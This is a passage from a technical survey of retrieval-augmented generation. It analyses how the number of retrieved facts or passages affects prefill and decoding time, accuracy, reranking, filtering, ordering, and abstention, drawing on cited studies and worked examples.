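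| Reader | Linear prefill time per 1,000 prompt tokens | Time per output token | Prompt tokens that cost as much as one output token | Prompt length at which the quadratic term overtakes the linear one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 24 ms | 7.8 ms | 329 | 19,000 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83 ms | 36.1 ms | 435 | 46,000 |
| Qwen3 8B | 206 ms | 71.3 ms | 347 | 75,000 |
| Qwen3 32B, compressed weights | 959 ms | 80.6 ms | 84 | 67,000 |

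On Qwen3 8B, ten triples add about 27 milliseconds, less than half the time it takes to generate one output token. Thirty add about 80 milliseconds. If the facts shorten the answer by one token, the time saved offsets the time added by 26 triples on this model, but by only about six on the 32B model.

These figures are less reliable for short prompts. Below 1,000 tokens, prefill time on the two larger Qwen models rises in steps, and for the 32B model one measurement in twenty was more than 27% away from the curve. Ten extra triples may therefore add no prefill time or increase it by a full step.

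The same study shows how much the answer's length matters. Zhang and Ma used the curves to compute how long Qwen3 8B takes to answer 90 questions about past conversations with three kinds of prompt. In the last row, the time to first token includes 0.09 seconds of searching. The prompt lengths are inferred from the fitted curve.

| Prompt | Length, roughly | Time to first token | Answer length | Total time |
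|---|---|---|---|---|
| conversation history without retrieval | 5,700 tokens | 1.40 s | 10 tokens | 2.15 s |
| only the sessions with the evidence | 1,400 tokens | 0.43 s | 27 tokens | 2.40 s |
| passages retrieved with BM25 | 2,300 tokens | 0.71 s | 56 tokens | 4.64 s |

The first token took three times as long to arrive with the longest prompt as with the shortest, but the full response finished earliest with the longest prompt. On the 32B model, where prompt tokens take relatively long to process, the total time was 7.25 seconds with the history prompt and 4.55 seconds with the evidence-only prompt. Ranking the three options by time to first token could give a different order from ranking them by total time.

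### When the quadratic cost matters

Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *REFRAG*, state that time to first token grows quadratically with prompt length. For the prompts of most retrieval systems this overstates the growth. In *FiDO*, de Jong, Zemlyanskiy and colleagues (2022) counted the multiplications in one layer of a Transformer encoder. For a single text of n tokens, with vectors of length d_v, the count is

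12·n·d_v² + 2·n²·d_v

The first term comes from the operations on individual tokens and the second from attention. They are equal when n = 6·d_v. Many models with about 8 billion weights use vectors of length 4,096, so the terms cross near 25,000 tokens. For a decoder-only model that skips the masked half of the attention scores, they would cross near 49,000. The measured crossing points, between 19,000 and 75,000 tokens, are of the same order. They differ partly because time also depends on how fast the hardware moves data.

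Thirty triples take about 400 tokens. At that length, the quadratic term adds less than half a millisecond to prefill time on Qwen3 8B. At 12,600 tokens, it makes up 14% of prefill time on the 8B model and 39% on the 0.6B model. If the 8B curve held at 128,000 tokens, ten times the longest prompt tested, prefill would take about 71 seconds, and the quadratic term would account for almost two thirds of that.

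### What each architecture computes once and what it repeats

Both architectures process the prompt once, then reuse its stored keys and values at every output step. In an encoder-decoder model, these keys and values come from the encoder's output, and only the decoder runs once the prompt has been encoded.

The causal mask roughly halves the number of attention scores needed in prefill, so the decoder-only design does not in itself make a model process the prompt more slowly than an encoder does.

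Baek and colleagues nevertheless gave architecture as the reason for a difference they measured. They timed readers on the WebQSP questions with Wikidata and divided each time by the same model's time without facts:

| Triples | T0 3B | T0 11B | T5 11B | OPT 2.7B | OPT 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.12 | 1.19 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 2.18 | 2.13 | 1.48 | 1.60 |
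| 10 | 1.07 | 3.83 | 3.11 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| 15 | 1.54 | 4.59 | 4.02 | 2.36 | 2.58 |
| 30 | 2.49 | 7.76 | 6.05 | 3.77 | 4.06 |

The paper's main text compares only T0 3B, an encoder-decoder model, with OPT 2.7B, a decoder-only model. After the first triple, generation time grows almost linearly, by about 7% of the baseline time per triple for T0 and 9% for OPT. T0 was faster with one or five triples than with none, and about as fast with ten as with none.

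T0 3B saved time because its answers shrank from an average of 32 tokens without facts to 15 with ten triples. If decoding took nearly all of the baseline time, generating 15 tokens would take 15/32, or 0.47, of the baseline. This is close to the 0.49 measured at K = 1, assuming the answers were already that short with one triple. The remaining time at K = 10, 0.60 of the baseline, would then be due to the longer prompt.

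Baek and colleagues wrote that OPT gets slower with more facts because it processes its input autoregressively, one token after another. But prefill normally processes the whole prompt in parallel, as *SIFT* (2026) describes. It can do this because the prompt's tokens are all known in advance and the attention mask does not force the model to process them one by one.

The larger table in the paper's appendix also contradicts the explanation. With 30 triples, the encoder-decoder models T0 11B and T5 11B took 7.76 and 6.05 times as long as their baselines, while the three OPT models took 3.77 to 4.28 times as long. T0 11B was never faster with facts than without, so the speed-up at small K is specific to T0 3B, not general to encoder-decoder models.

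The slowdown ratio also depends on how long a model takes without facts. T0 11B tends to reply with just a name, so its time without facts may already be short, which would make the same extra work on the prompt look like a larger slowdown. Likewise, OPT's ratio of 3.77 does not mean that OPT took more seconds than T0. Testing these explanations would require the length of each model's answers at each K. The appendix doesn't give these lengths for OPT, so longer answers could account for part of its slowdown.

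Whatever the cause, the slowdown is far larger than the measurements by Zhang and Ma would predict. Their measurements imply that Llama 3.2 3B, which is close to OPT 2.7B in size, would need about 4.6 seconds to write 128 tokens, and that ten triples would add 11 milliseconds, or 0.2%. OPT 2.7B took 89% longer with ten triples.

Processing many questions together could produce such a gap. A model that answers one question at a time spends most of each output step loading its weights from memory. In a large batch, one load serves every question, so each output token takes much less time per question, while the arithmetic for each prompt token stays the same. Suppose the two kinds of token take the same time, OPT always wrote 128 tokens, and the question was 20 tokens long. The baseline is then 148 tokens of work. Ten triples raise it to 278, a ratio of 1.88, and thirty raise it to 538, a ratio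 of 3.64. The measured ratios are 1.89 and 3.77. The match doesn't prove that the experiment ran this way, but it shows that parallel prefill is compatible with the linear growth in the table.

Baek and colleagues also measured generation time with whole web documents in place of triples. OPT 2.7B took 6.44 times as long as its baseline with ten documents and 9.35 times as long with fifteen. Ten documents exceeded the input limit of T5 and T0. Each additional document increased OPT's generation time by about six times as much as an additional triple did.

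### Fusion-in-Decoder: encoder time and decoder time

Fusion-in-Decoder encodes each passage separately, so the encoder's attention over K passages of n tokens needs K·n² scores instead of the (K·n)² needed to read them as one text. De Jong and colleagues calculated that the encoder performs about six times as many multiplications as the decoder, but when they timed a model with 40 passages, the model spent most of its time in the decoder.

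The bottleneck is moving data. At each output step the decoder does a small amount of arithmetic for one new token but has to load the keys and values of every passage token. For the attention from the decoder to the passages, the ratio of data loaded to arithmetic done is approximately

1/B + n_s/d_v

where B is the number of questions in the batch and n_s is the total number of passage tokens. Each passage, with its question, could take up to 256 tokens, so 40 passages could take 10,240. With vectors of length 768, as in the smaller T5 models, n_s/d_v is about 13. A larger batch does not reduce this term. More passages increase it in proportion.

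De Jong and colleagues removed the bottleneck with two changes. They kept attention to the passages in only one of every six decoder layers, and let all attention heads share one set of keys and values (multi-query attention). They then used part of the saved time for a much larger decoder. The next table shows the time per question with 40 passages on one Google TPU chip, and the percentage of Natural Questions answered with an exact match.

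| Version | Total time | Decoder time | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| all three changes | 15.8 ms | 2.0 ms | 48.2 |
| attention to passages in every layer | 19.2 ms | 5.4 ms | 47.9 |
| separate keys and values for each head | 60.8 ms | 47.0 ms | 48.2 |
| small decoder | 14.4 ms | 0.6 ms | 46.3 |

Sharing the keys and values cut total time by almost three quarters with no loss of accuracy on this test. Nearly all the remaining time is spent in the encoder, whose work grows with the number of passages.

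In *Optimizing Retrieval-augmented Reader Models via Token Elimination*, Berchansky, Izsak and colleagues (2023) measured how generation time in the original design splits between the encoder and decoder, forcing the model to write answers of fixed lengths for different numbers of passages. More passages made the encoder slower, but the decoder's share of the total time passed 50% after 15 output tokens and then approached 100%. An extra passage therefore adds time mainly through encoding when the answer is two words long, but mainly through the decoder attending to it again at every step when the answer is a paragraph.

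Discarding passage tokens during decoding can reduce that repeated work. After the model has written some of the answer, the method of Berchansky and colleagues averages the attention that each passage token receives in an early decoder layer and drops the lowest-scoring tokens for the rest of the answer. They also let the decoder skip its later layers when its prediction is already confident. Together, these changes cut generation time by up to 62.2% on MS MARCO, 54.9% on Natural Questions and 40.9% on ELI5 (questions that need long explanations), with at most a 2% drop in performance. On Natural Questions, though, discarding tokens contributed little, and most of the saving came from skipping layers.

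Discarding tokens sometimes improved the answers. On ELI5, using the token filter alone raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, from 26.24 to 26.65, but lowered the F1 score from 31.46 to 30.32. The researchers suggest that the model attends better to the important text without the redundant tokens.

### The same facts on two processors

For decoder-only models, how much time each extra fact adds depends heavily on the hardware. Ren (2026), in *MAM-AI*, timed a medical question-answering system for midwives that runs entirely on an Android tablet. Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, answered the questions, and the facts were passages from clinical guidelines. Ren ran 18 types of question three times each in every setting.

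| | Graphics processor (GPU) | Main processor (CPU) |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | about 1 s with 3 passages, 3.5 s with 15 | about 13 s with none, 55 s with 15 |
| Decoding | 11–18 s | 14–23 s |
| Total, 0 to 15 passages | 14–24 s | 28–85 s |

Each passage added roughly 2.8 seconds on the CPU and about 0.2 on the GPU. The GPU is much faster at the heavy arithmetic that prefill needs, while decoding is limited more by memory speed. With a limit of one minute per answer, the CPU version could use about five passages. The GPU version met the limit at every size. Ren ships the CPU version as the default because it works on more devices. It uses three passages and has a median time of about 43 seconds.

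The GPU's default low-precision arithmetic failed once the total context passed about 5,000 tokens, and the model then produced an endless row of asterisks. Higher precision fixed this but made prefill 2.1 to 2.5 times slower. Ren therefore capped the context at 4,096 tokens, which is too short to fit 20 passages for some questions.

All of these times may be too low for the finished system, because Ren measured them with an earlier prompt. Under that prompt, the model answered about a third of the questions with a short suggestion to see a doctor. The newer prompt produces longer answers, which take longer to decode at every K.

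### Storing and reusing the computation

Zhang and Ma turned off the most common way to avoid prefill, which is to reuse the keys and values from an earlier request. When two prompts begin with the same text, a server can reuse the keys and values up to the first token that differs.

Decoder-only models suit this method because the facts' keys and values are the same for every question if the facts come before the question. In Fusion-in-Decoder, the passage vectors depend on the question, so they cannot be reused for the next one. A system that encoded the passages without the question could store the vectors for reuse, but it would lose the benefit described in the previous section.

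Prompts with retrieved facts rarely share a beginning. Two questions about Alex Chilton may retrieve many of the same triples in different orders, and if their prompts start with the lowest-ranked triple, as KAPING's do, they will usually differ from the first fact. Increasing K also changes the start of such a prompt. Reuse works best when the facts are a fixed set in a fixed order.

Some systems search several times while answering one question, and successive searches often return the same documents. Ou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation via Instruction-Driven Representation Reduction of Retrieval Overlaps*, store each document's keys and values after the first search and load them when the document comes up again. A document's stored vectors also contain information from the documents that came before it, including some that the new search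 did not return, so the researchers add an instruction telling the model which documents are relevant and which to ignore.

They also speed up decoding by drawing guesses from the retrieved text. Answers often repeat phrases from the documents, so the system proposes a phrase, the model checks all its tokens in one pass, and the system keeps the tokens that match what the model would have written. With three documents per search, Ou and colleagues report average speed-ups of 2.79 times for prefill and 2.33 times for decoding, with no loss of quality. Including the searches, the whole process ran 2.0 times as fast on average, with individual results between 1.31 and 3.53. They tested Llama 2 and Vicuna, 2023 models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

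### Compressing the facts

Another approach shortens the reader's input. REFRAG splits the retrieved text into chunks of 8, 16 or 32 tokens, and a small separate encoder turns each chunk into a single vector. The reader, Llama 2 7B, receives these vectors in place of the tokens. The vectors don't depend on the question, so the system can compute them for the whole collection in advance. Another component picks the most useful chunks and passes them to the reader in full.

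Compression shortens the text much less when even a small share of the chunks is left uncompressed. If each chunk has k tokens and a share p of the chunks stays uncompressed, the text shrinks by a factor of k/(1 − p + kp). With k = 16 and a tenth of the chunks uncompressed, the factor is 6.4 instead of 16.

Lin and colleagues found that compressing 16,384 tokens of context in chunks of 16 made the time to first token 16.53 times shorter, or 8.59 times shorter when the system had to compute the chunk vectors during the request. Chunks of 32 made it about 31 times shorter. The gain is much smaller at the sizes typical of retrieval. With ten passages, the time was 5.26 times shorter, and the average score over 16 tasks matched the uncompressed model's.

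The average hides losses on some tasks. In this table, the two rows of each pair give the reader a prompt of about the same length:

| Reader and facts | Natural Questions | FEVER (fact checking) | BoolQ (yes/no questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 1 passage | 23.96 | 62.04 | 29.24 |
| REFRAG, 8 passages, chunks of 8 | 22.96 | 66.59 | 3.30 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10 passages | 26.08 | 65.44 | 30.00 |
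| REFRAG, 80 passages, chunks of 8 | 24.15 | 68.83 | 7.03 |

On Natural Questions, eight compressed passages did worse than one in plain text, so the extra facts did not make up for what compression lost. Scores on FEVER improved. The sharp drop on BoolQ is hard to attribute to lost knowledge, since random guessing should get about half of yes/no questions right and even the uncompressed model scored only 30. Scoring required a strict exact match, so many answers may have been marked wrong because of their form.

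These speed-ups apply to the time to first token, so the time to generate the whole answer falls by a smaller proportion. In the Qwen3 8B example with BM25 passages, prefill took about 0.62 of the 4.64 seconds. If compression made prefill 5.26 times faster and changed nothing else, the total would fall to about 4.14 seconds, a saving of 11%.

*KBLaM* (2024) keeps triples out of the prompt. An encoder converts each triple into a key and a value, and small trained adapters turn these into a "knowledge token" for every layer of the reader. The question's tokens attend to the knowledge tokens, but the knowledge tokens do not attend to each other or pass through the layers. A layer computes N·(N + M) attention scores for N prompt tokens and M triples, so the number of scores grows linearly with M. A 30-token question with 1,000 triples needs about 31,000 scores per attention head. Writing the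 same triples into the prompt at 13 tokens each would make it 13,030 tokens long and require about 170 million scores, or half that with a causal mask.

A single key and value must hold the whole triple, and they may not have room for a long name or an exact date. The triples also still share each question token's attention. With this kind of method, a distractor takes little computation to process but can mislead the model as much as before.

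### Readers that reason before they answer

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, whereas the answers in Zhang and Ma's comparison were a few dozen tokens long. If the time per token holds for outputs longer than the 64 tokens they timed, their curves suggest that Qwen3 8B would take very roughly 71 seconds to write 1,000 tokens of reasoning. By the same estimate, ten triples would add 0.03 seconds to prefill and about 0.08 seconds to decoding, because the model would attend to slightly more context for each output token.

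The indirect effect could be much larger than the direct one. Lee and colleagues found that models wrote longer chains of reasoning when the distractor was more similar to the question. If ten triples lengthened the reasoning by only 5%, the 50 extra tokens would take about 3.6 seconds, more than thirty times the direct effect. But a gold fact that lets the model answer early could save more time than the ten triples add. Timing a reasoning model at each K therefore requires recording the number of reasoning tokens as well as the seconds.

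## Choosing how many facts to include

A designer who has a set of questions with known answers, similar to those that users will ask, can choose K in four steps.

1. Measure recall at K for the retriever that the system will use. This needs no calls to the reader, so it can cover many values of K. If the questions need several facts, count a question only when all of them are among the top K. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, found that retrieval returns one relevant passage far more reliably than every passage a question requires.
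2. Run the actual reader at K = 0 and at several values up to the point where recall levels off, following the checklist for a fair sweep.
3. Time complete answers at each K on the hardware that will run the system, and drop any K that exceeds the time limit.
4. Find the remaining K with the highest accuracy, then take the smallest K whose accuracy the test cannot tell apart from it.

If the test has very few questions, step 4 will always favour the smallest K, because the test can't detect differences in accuracy between values of K. To prevent this, the designer should decide in advance how much accuracy loss is acceptable, and accept a smaller K only if the confidence interval for the loss stays within that limit.

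### A worked example

The table applies the steps to OPT 2.7B on the 1,466 WebQSP questions with Wikidata. Baek and colleagues measured the times and most of the recall figures. They gave the accuracy as a number only at K = 10 and plotted the rest, so the other accuracies in the table are illustrative and follow the pattern they describe for OPT.

| K | Recall at K | Accuracy | Time (no facts = 1) |
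|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.4% (measured) | 41.0% (illustrative) | 1.12 (measured) |
| 5 | 55.0% (illustrative) | 48.5% (illustrative) | 1.48 (measured) |
| 10 | 64.4% (measured) | 49.5% (measured) | 1.89 (measured) |
| 30 | 70.7% (measured) | 40.0% (illustrative) | 3.77 (measured) |

K = 30 gives the highest recall but the lowest accuracy, and it takes twice as long as K = 10. K = 1 is fast but loses 8.5 points of accuracy. The choice is between K = 5 and K = 10, which differ in accuracy by 1 point, or 15 questions.

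Suppose going from 10 triples to 5 turns 75 right answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right. The standard error of the change in accuracy is √135/1,466, or 0.8 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from a 2.6-point loss to a 0.5-point gain. A designer who can accept a 3-point loss would take K = 5 and save 22% of the generation time, while one who can accept only a 1-point loss would keep K = 10 or test more questions.

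With four times as many questions and the same proportions, the interval would run from a loss of 0.2 to 1.8 points. The two accuracies would be distinguishable, so a rule without a stated limit would switch to K = 10 even though the estimated loss had not changed.

The time column matters less on other systems. Zhang and Ma measured the speed of Qwen3 8B answering one question at a time. At that speed, going from 5 triples to 10 would add about 13 milliseconds, so the choice would depend on accuracy alone.

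Any change to the retrieval step means repeating the first measurement. Baek and colleagues also tried a second embedding model, TAS-B, which had a recall of 37.7% at K = 1, against 33.4% for MPNet, but both reached 70.7% at K = 30. Adding triples two steps from the question's entity lowered recall at K = 10 on this test set from 64.4% to 62.6%. On Mintaka, it raised recall at K = 30 from 35.4% to 40.0%, but recall at K = 10 by only about 1 point. A wider pool of candidates therefore tends to need a larger K.

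The right number of facts also depends on how long each one is. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Reliable Interpretation of Radio Regulations* (2025), retrieval accuracy with 300-character chunks was 0% when 3 chunks were retrieved, 73% with 5 and 91% with 7. With 150-character chunks, it was still 1% with 7, which hold about as much text as three or four of the longer chunks.

Other recent sweeps also found that small values of K were enough. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the best results at K = 3 in one specialist field and K = 5 in another, with results declining at higher K. In *AtomicRAG* (2026), which retrieves small units of knowledge, accuracy levelled off at about K = 10. The prompt grew from 3,245 tokens at K = 1 to 6,230 at K = 25, or about 124 tokens per added unit, so the last 15 units added roughly 1,900 tokens but improved accuracy little.

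For some questions, no value of K works well. *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text* (2026) tested questions whose answers depend on many pieces of text. Raising K improved recall, but accuracy barely changed, and for one system it eventually fell.

### Reranking and filtering

A reranker re-sorts the retriever's top results, so it can raise recall at a small K without adding facts to the prompt. It is often a cross-encoder, which takes the question and a candidate fact together as input and returns one score.

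In *Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025), a reranker raised the recall of good evidence in the top 10 from 0.592 to 0.835 in about the same time. But better retrieval does not always lead to better answers. On questions about the radio regulations, a 14-billion-parameter model scored 36% without retrieval, 59% with retrieval and 60% with retrieval and reranking, each with a standard error of 1 point. With larger chunks and a higher K, the retrieval score there already exceeded 95% without reranking, so the reranker probably had little to improve.

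A filter shortens the list instead of re-sorting it. It can do harm, because it sometimes removes the gold fact. Let a1 and a0 be the reader's accuracy with and without a gold fact, as before, and let a1′ be its accuracy with a gold fact and no distractors. If the filter loses the gold fact in a share x of the questions that had one, it breaks even on those questions at

x = (a1′ − a1) / (a1′ − a0)

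With a1 = 0.80, a1′ = 0.85 and a0 = 0.25, x is 0.083. A filter that raises accuracy by 5 points when it keeps the gold fact will therefore lower overall accuracy if it drops that fact in more than one question out of twelve.

The simplest filter drops every fact whose similarity to the question falls below a threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Proposed Techniques to Reduce Energy Consumption* (2026) tested three thresholds with Llama 3.1 8B on 2,606 questions. Without a filter, the system answered 619 correctly. A threshold of 0.68 did no significant harm, and 0.78 improved accuracy by 1.7%, or about 10 more correct answers. At 0.88, accuracy dropped by 71.3%, or about 440 fewer correct answers. Setting the threshold too high does much more harm than setting it too low, so a low threshold is safer.

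Restricting the candidates before ranking has a similar purpose. KAPING ranks only triples attached to the question's entity. *GuidedRAG* (Jansen op de Haar, Stähle and Gatti, 2026) applies the idea to text about the Roman Empire by ranking only passages linked to a specified entity, and reports 14.0–15.8% better retrieval relevance. Each test question comes with its entity, so this result doesn't account for entity-linking errors. The main evaluation also measures retrieval rather than answers.

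A language model can also do the filtering. In *Mitigating Large Language Model Hallucinations via Autonomous Knowledge Graph-based Retrofitting* (2023), Guan, Liu and colleagues split the retrieved triples into chunks and had the model pick the critical ones from each, because 2023 models handled long lists badly. They used the selected triples to check and correct a draft answer. Accuracy improved on three question sets, but they tested only 50 questions from each, and the gain from the whole procedure does not show how much the filtering contributed.

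### Ordering the facts

Reordering the facts costs almost no time. Jin and colleagues put the best-ranked passages at the two ends of the list, where many readers use them best, and the worst in the middle. With k passages, the one ranked i goes to position

(i + 1)/2 if i is odd, and (k + 1) − i/2 if i is even

The rule puts six passages in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. Tests of the rule used Gemma 2 9B and Mistral-Nemo 12B, two retrievers and two question sets. The gain was negligible when K, the number of retrieved passages, was small, but significant and consistent when K was large.

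The rule assumes that a model makes the best use of passages at both ends of the prompt. Llama 2 7B did so only for passages at the end, so the rule would put its best passage in a poor place. Iratni and colleagues gave Flan-T5-XL five passages and placed the relevant ones at the beginning, in the middle or at the end. Exact match was 0.545, 0.539 and 0.557 respectively. This spread of under 2 points is consistent with the finding that order matters little when K is small.

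*A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports a larger effect at K = 5. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B answered 36.2% of questions correctly with five selected passages in the retriever's original order, but 33.8% when the same passages were sorted by a language model's relevance score, best first. Sorting facts by a new score can therefore cancel part of the benefit of selecting them.

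### A separate K for each question

A fourth or fifth fact doesn't help a model answer a question that needs only two. Iratni and colleagues (December 2025) trained a small classifier to predict from the question whether it needed two, three or four passages, and it was right 87.3% of the time. They compared using its prediction as K with using K = 5 for every question. The table gives exact-match scores with their strongest retriever.

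| Passages in the prompt | MuSiQue | MultihopRAG | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| top 5 for every question | 0.177 | 0.601 | 0.488 |
| top K, with K from the classifier | 0.162 | 0.619 | 0.486 |
| K from the classifier, and a language model picks that many of the top 5 | 0.199 | 0.625 | 0.529 |

The classifier alone did worse than the fixed K on two of the three datasets. Better predictions would not have solved this. With a different retriever on MuSiQue, setting K to the true number of needed passages scored 0.128, against 0.141 for K = 5. A needed passage often ranks fourth or fifth, so a K of 2 leaves it out.

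Adding Mistral Nemo, a model with 12 billion weights, to choose among the top five passages solved the problem but required an extra model call per question. The classifier still helped, since the score on MuSiQue was only 0.171 when Mistral Nemo also decided how many passages to keep.

Iratni and colleagues also simulated a retriever that always ranks the needed passages first. The best fixed value, K = 4, scored 0.523. Setting K for each question scored 0.535 with the classifier and 0.564 with the true number, gains of only about 1 and 4 points. This kind of classifier would help little in a system whose questions nearly all need one fact, because the number to predict hardly varies.

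### Having a model judge each document

*A Single Pass* (November 2026) tested whether judging documents several times is better than judging them once. In the basic method, a language model scores each candidate document from 0 to 5 for relevance, and the highest-scoring ones go into the prompt. Versions that use more computation average three judgments, add judges for consistency and conflict between documents, or leave the document selection unchanged and take a vote over three answers.

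The table shows the accuracy of Mistral 7B when its context has room for three documents. CONFLICTS contains questions whose web results disagree, and RAMDocs mixes misinformation with documents about people or things that share a name.

| Method | Model calls for N candidates | CONFLICTS | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| first three documents, no judgment | 1 | 56.1 | 16.4 |
| one relevance judgment each | N + 1 | 63.7 | 19.2 |
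| average of three quality judgments each | 3N + 1 | 64.1 | 18.4 |
| relevance, consistency and conflict judges | 2N + 2 | 65.8 | 18.6 |
| vote over three answers | 3 | 56.1 | 16.4 |

One judgment per document produced nearly all the gain. The three judges scored 2 points higher on CONFLICTS, a difference of five questions out of 237, and scored lower on RAMDocs.

The benefit of judging depends heavily on K, the number of documents in the prompt. On CONFLICTS, judging raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B by 11.4 points with three documents, 6.8 with five and 2.1 with ten, when almost every candidate fitted in the prompt. Mistral 7B could reach the same accuracy with less computation by using a larger K instead of judging. It scored 65.8% with five unjudged documents and 63.7% with three judged ones. Judging the five documents lowered its score to 63.7%.

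A controlled test on TriviaQA mixed up to five useful passages with five distractors and put five of these passages in the prompt. Judging each passage's relevance once raised accuracy from 71.4% to 78.2% when the distractors came from other questions. When another model had written the distractors to support a wrong answer, judging raised accuracy from 41.6% to 47.8%, still about 30 points lower than with distractors from other questions.

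A cross-encoder can judge relevance in place of a language model. Two cross-encoders, MiniLM and BGE, beat the language model's relevance judgment on CONFLICTS (68.4% and 67.9%) and on Natural Questions (35.2% and 36.2%), but did slightly worse on RAMDocs. The larger gains on two other datasets, such as a rise from 11.6% to 24.0% on MuSiQue, overstate what a working system would gain, because the candidates there were not ranked by a retriever.

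### Training the reader on irrelevant passages

Training can make a model less sensitive to K, the number of retrieved passages. In 2024, Yoran, Wolfson, Ram and Berant trained a model with one passage per question, either relevant or random. Jin and colleagues, who describe that work, wanted a method for much longer lists, so they trained Gemma 2 9B, Mistral-Nemo 12B and Gemini 1.0 Pro on 50,000 examples. In each example, the model had to answer a question correctly using a list of retrieved passages, useful or not.

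The trained models beat the ordinary chat versions on nine question sets that training had not covered, and their accuracy changed less as K grew. A version that also learned to write out which passages were relevant before answering did even better, but it writes more tokens per answer.

Gemma 2 9B did best at every tested K when trained on 40 passages per question, the most its prompt could hold, even when the test used fewer. Fusion-in-Decoder had also done better when trained on many passages. Training on a mix of passages from two retrievers worked better than training on passages from one, even when the test used a retriever not seen in training. Hard distractors differ between retrievers, so a reader trained on those from one may still be misled by those from another.

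### Declining to answer

Sometimes no value of K retrieves the needed fact, and the system does better to say it cannot answer. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question "Which country does Ali live in?", because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

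This definition does not require a known answer, so a system can apply it to live questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one example, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases. When Joren and colleagues used it to measure the share of questions with sufficient context, the share rose modestly as prompts grew from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens and hardly at all from 6,000 to 10,000. A designer without answer labels could measure this share instead of recall in the first step of the procedure.

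Retrieved text made the models of 2024 less willing to decline:

| Reader | Declined without retrieval | Declined with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this drop is desirable, since retrieval supplied many answers. But when the context was insufficient, all the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Newer reader models can also decline too often. For example, adding one random passage made Gemma 3 decline questions it could answer.

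Declining whenever the context is insufficient would lose some correct answers, because the larger models were still right in 35–62% of such cases. In the WebQSP example, with recall of 64.4% at K = 10, a1 = 0.80 and a0 = 0.25, the system gets 60.4% of questions right and 39.6% wrong. If it declined whenever retrieval missed the gold fact, it would get 51.5% right and 12.9% wrong. Losing 9 points of correct answers to avoid 27 points of wrong ones is worthwhile in a medical system, but perhaps not in a quiz game.

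Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer is correct. A small statistical model turns the two into a risk score, and the system declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold set by the designer. The share of correct answers among the questions the system still answered rose by up to 2–10%, depending on the model. The sufficiency label didn't help Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, where that model answered only 18.4% of questions correctly. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well. The trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined, and Mistral answered fewer questions correctly because it declined more often.

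### Recall or precision

Researchers disagree about whether a designer should focus on finding every gold fact or on keeping distractors out. Much of the disagreement comes from differences between their experiments.

| Work | Favours | Gold facts in the prompt | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canedo | recall | always, in the precision tests | triples from nearby entities or other questions |
| Banerjee and colleagues | recall | only if retrieved | news passages from the same collection |
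| Gao and colleagues | precision | always | up to about 1,000 hard passages |
| *Less but Sufficient* | precision | always, in the distractor test | two triples attached to the answer path |

*Less but Sufficient* (November 2026) builds short prompts from a knowledge graph that contain little besides the answer path. Adding two distractors attached to that path reduced accuracy by 19–56% (relative). The instruction allowed the models to decline to answer, so some of the loss may be refusals. These distractors are about as hard as triples can be, because they share an entity with the facts the model must follow.

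Canedo, who used milder distractors, found no evidence that pruning the triples improves accuracy, though it may save tokens. Banerjee and colleagues found that easy distractors did no harm in short prompts. When two facts were planted among about 2,000 tokens of unrelated sentences, every leading model they tested combined the facts correctly and cited both in at least 98% of trials.

The case for recall comes from a different experiment, on a collection of 609 news articles with questions that need two to four facts. The retriever searched passages of 256 tokens, with K between 4 and 200. At realistic values of K, missing facts limited the system more than the reader did. The sample had only 50 questions, and the comparison prompts, which always included the right articles, drew on a smaller pool of text, so the experiment shows that missing facts were the larger problem but not exactly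 by how much.

The break-even formula for filters allows a comparison of the two positions. Suppose a1′ is 0.80 without distractors and a0 is 0.25. If distractors lower the reader's accuracy by 19%, the smallest loss in *Less but Sufficient*, a1 is 0.65, and a filter that removes them breaks even when it loses the gold fact in 28% of the questions that had one. If distractors do no harm, as in Canedo's tests, a filter that loses any gold facts lowers accuracy overall. The decision depends on how much distractors lower a1 with the designer's own retriever and reader, which the sweep with fixed gold facts measures.

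When recall is still low, as on Mintaka (25% at K = 10), better retrieval can help far more than removing irrelevant facts from the prompt. Precision matters more once recall has levelled off, especially if the reader model is small or the irrelevant facts are about the same entity as the question.

### Agents that gather facts over many steps

The number of results in a search agent's prompt grows as it works. The agent reasons, calls a search tool, reads the results and searches again, sometimes dozens of times, and each result normally stays in the prompt. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, studied four open models on three sets of hard search questions. Each query returned ten results, and an agent could take up to 100 turns.

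As the accumulated text grew, the agents more often gave up or gave answers they admitted they had not confirmed. Hard questions also tend to need longer searches, so this trend alone does not show that the text caused the failures. The researchers got better evidence by keeping only the last three turns. These two kinds of failure then almost disappeared, but many more searches ended without an answer because the agents had lost their earlier progress.

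They then compared seven ways of managing the text. Three summarize it, one when it reaches a set length, one after ten turns, and one when the agent seems stuck. Once the text reaches a set length, "Discard all" deletes every tool result except the last. "Keep latest" keeps the last three turns in full and drops older tool results, and a variant also summarizes when the text gets long. In the last, FoldAgent, the main agent hands tasks to sub-agents that return only a summary.

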